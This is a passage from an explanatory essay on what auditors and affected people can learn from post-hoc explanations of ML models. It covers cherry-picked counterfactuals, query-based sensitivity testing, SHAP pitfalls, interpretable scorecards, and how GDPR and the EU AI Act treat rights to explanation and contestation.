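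SHAP doesn't fit the framework because its scores come with neither a region nor a rule. As a result, no decision about another applicant could contradict the scores, though an auditor can still check that they add up correctly.

This auditor can't choose inputs or see the model's weights, but other work relaxes these limits. Two papers study checks that can choose inputs. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) looks for the largest box around an input in which an explanation holds with high probability. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies a verifier who changes parts of a language model's input to test the model's account of what influenced its answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures how an auditor's success depends on access, data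 and compute.

### True explanations that hide something

An explanation can have no local loss and still mislead, because the provider may have chosen it from several true ones. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own standard he should have told her that instead.

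Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a fixed procedure, which consists of the models, the explanation methods and a criterion for ranking the results. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one. But the auditor sees only the procedure the provider reports.

In another of their examples, a woman of 30 earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Of five counterfactuals, the one with the fewest changes alters her gender and adds €3,000 to her income. A provider who wants to hide the role of gender can look through the list and then announce that he ranks by distance, which looks innocent because distance is a respectable criterion. After rescaling the features, the nearest counterfactual gives her a permanent job, €1,000 more income and one more year of age, at a distance of 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the one that changes her gender.

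They tested detection on a standard census dataset, using a program that changes features at random until the model's decision flips. The simulated provider avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, marital status or relationship. When the provider claimed to rank counterfactuals by distance and shared its code and random seeds, rerunning the procedure revealed the cherry-picking. When it claimed to rank them by the number of changes, which often produces ties, none of the first ten cases revealed the cherry-picking, but 8 of the first 100 did. At that rate, a random check of ten cases would miss it 43% of the time, and an auditor would need to check 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching it.

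Cherry-picking is harder to detect without the seeds because honest results also vary. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same seeds, but one could change any feature and the other had to leave the sensitive ones alone. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average. An auditor therefore can't recognise cherry-picking from the quality of the explanations.

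She might do better by counting how often sensitive features appear in the explanations. If an honest procedure changed one of them in 10% of cases, the chance that 100 independent explanations would include none is about 1 in 38,000. But she would need to know the rate for an honest procedure, and the provider could reply that he leaves out sex because nobody can act on advice to change it.

If the auditor has only the explanations, and the model, method and criterion could be anything, she can't rule out any account the provider gives. Limiting the function class helps here too. Suppose a bank says its model is linear, but one refused applicant learns that a higher income would have got her the loan, and another that a lower income would have. No linear model can produce both explanations, so the bank's claim must be false.

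A successful rerun shows that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation, but it can't rule out that the provider tried other procedures first and discarded the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that each industry agree on standard methods and ranking criteria, and that providers commit to their random seeds in advance.

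## What an audit can still establish

An auditor who sees only other people's decisions and explanations can establish very little. She can establish much more if she can run the model, read its weights or require guarantees from the provider. She can then answer many questions without a local explanation.

### Asking the model directly

A hospital that wants to know whether its X-ray classifier responds to the watermark on one image can delete the watermark and run the classifier again. This takes one query, and none of the theorems rules it out, because the hospital observes the answer instead of inferring it from an attribution score.

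It takes more work to show that no small change to a feature matters. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a user who tries $n$ random values of a feature, each at most $\delta$ above its current value, and who concludes that the model is sensitive to the feature if any output changes. She never raises a false alarm. If the model has a Lipschitz bound of $L$ and its output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, they put her chance of noticing at

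$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

If a model has Lipschitz constant $L$, an output that has moved by $\varepsilon$ at one value can't return to its starting level within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. Any query in that stretch of length $2\varepsilon/L$ reveals the change. With $L = 1$, an output change of 0.01 and a feature change of up to 0.05, the stretch makes up 40% of the range, so five independent, uniformly random queries detect the change 92% of the time.

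This is slightly too optimistic. If the output changes only at the very top of the range, half of the stretch lies outside it. Each query then has a 20% chance of success, so five queries give her only a 67% chance of at least one success, and she needs eleven to get above 90%.

She can do better than random choice by spacing her queries evenly. If she tries the values 0.008, 0.025 and 0.042 above the current one, every value in the range is less than 0.01 from one of them, so she is certain to find the change with three queries.

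Testing many features together takes far more queries. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the formula's 40% becomes $0.4^{10}$, so she needs about 22,000 random queries for a 90% chance of success. If the change is in the far corner of the range, the chance per query falls to $0.2^{10}$, and she needs about 22 million. Trying every combination of three values per feature takes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ queries and is certain to work if the Lipschitz bound measures distance by the largest change in any one feature.

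No method can do much better in the worst case. Each of 59,049 possible models responds to the features only in its own small region, and the regions don't overlap. A query can expose at most one of these models, so any method without false alarms needs about 53,000 queries to have a 90% chance of detecting whichever one is being audited. Bilodeau and colleagues' figure of roughly 20,000 is therefore too low, though they correctly prove that the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features.

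The guarantee also depends on knowing $L$. With $L = 100$, even a single feature takes about 250 queries. Knowing $L$ wouldn't let an auditor distinguish Models A and B using SHAP or Integrated Gradients, since both models had the same Lipschitz bound and the same score.

Testing a model directly can take much less computation than estimating SHAP values. To find out which attributions were right, Bilodeau and colleagues ran each network at 20 evenly spaced values of a feature, or 200 runs for ten features. Their SHAP estimates on tabular data used 500 subsets of features and 100 background examples, which can take 50,000 runs per explanation.

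An auditor can use a single query to find out what score a language model gives a job application if "nurse" becomes "doctor", provided the output doesn't vary between runs. With Llama's vocabulary, checking every replacement for one token takes about 128,000 queries, and checking every replacement for two takes 16 billion. An auditor can therefore settle specific questions about a frontier model, but not whether any change of wording would alter its answer.

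### Explanations with a guarantee

An applicant usually can't run the bank's model, but the bank can attach a guarantee to her explanation. If the bank can prove that the model has a Lipschitz bound of 2, and her score is 0.3 below the threshold, no change smaller than 0.15 can get her the loan. If the bank also gives her a counterfactual at a distance of 0.2, she knows the nearest one is between 0.15 and 0.2 away, which is almost as good as having a strong counterfactual.

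Provable bounds for large networks are usually far too loose for this. Exact searches, such as the one by Mohammadi and colleagues, avoid this problem but can take too long on large networks. The regions that Dhurandhar and colleagues find by querying the model hold only with high probability.

Another option is to change the model so that a guarantee becomes easy. Instead of $f$, the bank could deploy its average over noisy copies of the input,

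$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x + \sigma Z)\bigr],$$

where $Z$ is standard normal noise. If the outputs of $f$ lie between 0 and 1, the curvature of $g$ is at most about $0.49/\sigma^2$, because the averaging flattens any bump much narrower than $\sigma$. This holds however large or complicated the network is.

With $\sigma = 0.1$, or £10,000 of income, the bound is $\beta = 49$. The gradient then predicts the score to within 0.01 for changes of up to about £2,000. SmoothGrad estimates this gradient, so it becomes informative if the bank decides with $g$ and tells applicants so. If the bank keeps deciding with $f$, the guarantee doesn't apply to its decisions.

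Averaging over noise requires many runs for each decision, up to about 10,000 to estimate the average to within 0.01. It also blurs rules that should be sharp, such as a minimum age of 18. For text, the noise would apply to embeddings, and the guaranteed distance might be too small to include any other word.

### Giving the auditor the weights or the training data

An auditor with the weights knows exactly which function she is dealing with, so the function class has only one member. Every explanation is then trivial in Günther and colleagues' sense. It can still save her time by suggesting where to look, but it can't tell her anything she couldn't compute. Some of the other limits remain:

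| Limit | With the weights | With the training data and procedure as well |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation rules out no pattern of outputs | Removed | Removed |
| Too few applicants fall in the explained region | Removed if she can generate realistic inputs there | Easier, because she can see which inputs are realistic |
| The provider picked one of several true explanations | She can search for the others | She can search for the others |
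| Retraining changes the main reason | Remains | She can measure how often |
| Similar people need opposite advice | Remains | Remains |
| A complex model can need a long explanation | Remains | Remains |

The second row matters most for the outside auditor's problem. If an explanation covers one applicant in a billion, collecting 400 real applicants from its region is hopeless, but running the model on 400 generated ones may take seconds. Realistic inputs in the region are harder to define for photographs.

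Training data also make it possible to measure how much a decision depended on chance. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proposes training many models by the same procedure, varying choices such as the random seed, and counting how many would have decided the other way. Suppose 14 of 20 models refuse an applicant a loan and 6 would grant it. If she should get the loan, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if she shouldn't, 30% are. Assuming the 20 models are representative, the procedure had at least a 30% chance of producing a model that misjudges her.

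The models' disagreement shows that the bank's data and methods don't settle her case, so the bank would need some other reason for preferring the model it deployed. It doesn't imply that the refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the right decision, all 14 models that refused her are correct, including the bank's.

### Questions about the whole population

An audit can answer some questions without assuming anything about the model's complexity, because those questions concern averages. For example, a random sample of 1,000 decisions is enough to estimate a bank's approval rate to within about three percentage points, though an auditor can infer little from that estimate about any particular applicant.

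Another such question is whether the model needs a certain feature, which practitioners often decide from the feature's average absolute SHAP score. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg prove that a model can depend heavily on a feature even when every SHAP score for that feature is exactly zero. Their counterexample uses data on a ring, but a simpler one needs only three kinds of applicant.

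Let $x_1$ be $-1$, 0 or 1 if an applicant's income fell, stayed the same or rose last year, and let $x_2$ be 1 if she is retired and 0 if she works. A third of applicants work and had a fall in income, a third work and had a rise, and a third are retired with no change. The model's risk score is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(6x_2 - 1),$$

so it gives these groups 1, −1 and 0.

For a working applicant whose income rose, interventional SHAP can reveal $x_1$ first and average over $x_2$, which mixes in retired people with rising incomes. No such people exist, but the model would give them a score of 5, so the expected output rises from 0 to 1. If SHAP reveals $x_1$ second, the expected output falls from 0 to −1. The two changes cancel, and $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0. It also gets 0 for the other two groups, so its average attribution is 0. But anyone who drops $x_1$ can no longer tell the riskiest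 applicants from the safest.

The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the scores, so that the invented combinations are scored too. In the example, this raises the average absolute score of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.67. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg prove that if a feature's scores are zero at all such combinations, the model doesn't depend on that feature at any of them, and so doesn't depend on it on the real data either.

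The proof writes the SHAP score as $A - B$, where $A$ averages the expected outputs with the feature known and $B$ averages those with it unknown. $B$ can't depend on the feature. If the score is zero everywhere, $A$ equals $B$, so $A$ doesn't depend on the feature either. The hard part is to show that computing $A$ loses no information about $f$, which means that $f$ can't depend on the feature. This step uses Lie theory, a branch of algebra that deals with operations whose order matters.

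In practice, scores are small rather than zero. Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and there are $d$ features. If a feature's average score on the shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function that doesn't use the feature has a mean squared difference from $f$ of less than $d^2\varepsilon$. With ten features, guaranteeing a typical difference below 0.1 requires an average score of at most 0.0001, and an average of 0.01 guarantees nothing. A similar result, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP even if it estimates the true SHAP values badly.

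The guarantee is also limited to the shuffled data, where the combinations of features found in real applicants may be rare. If 20 yes-or-no features always agree in the real data, with half the applicants all "yes" and half all "no", each of these two combinations makes up only about one millionth of the shuffled data. The error on real applicants could be about 500,000 times the average error on the shuffled data.

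A direct test avoids both problems. For each real applicant, the auditor replaces only the feature in question with the value from another random applicant and runs the model again. If the squared change in output averages 0.01, then averaging the feature out of the model changes its output on real applicants by at most 0.01 in mean squared difference. About 15,000 applicants, with two runs each, are enough to estimate that average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A large change doesn't prove that the model needs the feature, since the replacement may create combinations of features that no real person could have. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg agree that there are better ways to drop features than SHAP, but they aimed to make the common practice of using it safe.

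### Models that are simple by design

Most of these difficulties would disappear if a bank used a short scorecard. The bank might give two points for an income above £40,000 and one for three years in the same job, subtract two for a missed payment, and lend to anyone with at least two points. An applicant could then work out her own result, and what it would be if any of these facts were different, without having to trust an explanation algorithm.

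The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use simple models for high-stakes decisions and stop explaining black boxes. According to Günther and colleagues, she objected to post-hoc methods because they can be "misleading and often wrong". Part of her argument is that an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere could replace it, so one that can't must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes that simple models have to be less accurate. In one of her examples, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used.

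The main objection to using simple models instead is that they can be less accurate. People adopted post-hoc explanations partly because they work with any model, so people can keep the most accurate one. If a simple model gets one more decision in a hundred wrong, a bank with 100,000 applicants makes 1,000 more mistakes, and the people affected may not think a clearer explanation makes up for it. For images and open-ended text, no model that a person could read performs nearly as well as a large network.

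For tabular data, Rudin's position is much stronger. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that gradients did better on their tabular networks because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. If so, explanations work best where a bank might not have needed a complicated model. The bank would still have to try a simple model to find out, and finding a good one can take more work than training a network.

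A very deep decision tree is simple in form, but nobody can read it. Retraining is also a problem for simple models, even linear ones. The scorecard shows the applicant exactly how the bank decided, but doesn't show that the bank chose the right scorecard.

### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this phrase appears in Articles 13 to 15, while "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but aren't binding, so lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

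The EU's Court of Justice largely settled this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

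On a modest reading, the ruling requires nothing that the theorems rule out. The Court rejected the formula, the only explanation certain to be completely faithful, so it can't have expected a short text to determine every output. It suggested something close to a counterfactual, which a bank can establish with one query. The bank could also run the model at 100 evenly spaced incomes, holding everything else fixed, and graph the scores. If incomes up to £100,000 are scaled to values from 0 to 1 and the model has a Lipschitz bound of 1, the score at any income in that range is within 0.005 of the nearest plotted score.

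The impossibility theorems matter if people infer more from a counterfactual than it states. A counterfactual guarantees nothing about similar inputs, and the law, as the Court read it, doesn't clearly require such a guarantee.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people subject to certain significant decisions based on a high-risk system can also demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The deployer, such as a bank, must provide these explanations, even though it may have bought the model and have no access to its weights.

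The "main elements" requirement is hard to satisfy if it means the features with the highest attribution scores, because those features can depend on the method, the baseline and the training run. A bank could more safely report which changes to the input would have altered the decision, and say when several features matter about equally.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, as a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry notes (Sozialministerium, 2025). In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments, which *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes as mostly buying time. The main deadline for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers is now 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). It is less clear whether the right itself was postponed, because Article 86 is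 in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on the classification of systems as high-risk.

Several researchers have tried to translate such duties into technical requirements. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, find that different areas of European law require explanations to have different properties, and that current methods fall short especially on correctness and on indicating confidence. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by their faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A high rank wouldn't guarantee that recipients learn anything new from an explanation, since repeating the prediction is faithful, robust and simple.

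Two other objections are more basic. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the law's aims when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests, because the provider can choose among many methods and settings. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls rights to explanation "reassuring but ultimately misleading", because legal and machine reasoning differ too much. The first objection seems stronger because it identifies a specific problem, and letting someone other than the provider choose the question and the method could partly fix it.

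### Contesting a decision

The GDPR also lets people contest decisions made solely by automated means, and one reason for explaining a decision is to help them do so. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations are bad at this. Suppose an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £30,100 would have been enough. If two people this similar should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be the approval at £30,100, in which case her refusal was correct.

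LIME gives even weaker evidence. If it indicates that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, the model's estimates are probably wrong for some inputs close to hers. The error may be too small to change any decision, and it may not affect her own estimate. Most models make errors somewhere, so a bank has little reason to concede.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of stronger evidence. One is disagreement between equally good models, as with the 20 models above. Another is an error in her data that would reverse the decision if corrected, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name. The third is relevant evidence the model didn't use. For example, if software flags a student's essay as cheating, she could produce dated drafts of it.

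They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this, including "what-if" access, which would let an applicant run the model on a few inputs of her choice. The people affected could then query the model directly, as auditors can. They concede that this access could expose trade secrets and that training many models costs money. Limiting the number of queries seems a reasonable compromise, since an applicant needs only one to test a corrected record, while copying the model would take far more.

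The European consumer organisation BEUC puts more weight on the explanation itself. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) describes the AI Act's right to explanation as essential for accountability and redress, because people can't challenge scoring they know nothing about. Freiesleben and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that an error somewhere nearby can be a starting point for a challenge.

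An explanation can also help without revealing anything reliable about the model's other outputs. A bank might refuse a loan and give a payment missed in March as the reason. If the applicant never missed a payment, she knows which record to dispute. A complete list of her data would have included the same error, but she might not have spotted it among 200 entries. Once the bank corrects the record, it can run the model again to see whether the error caused the refusal.
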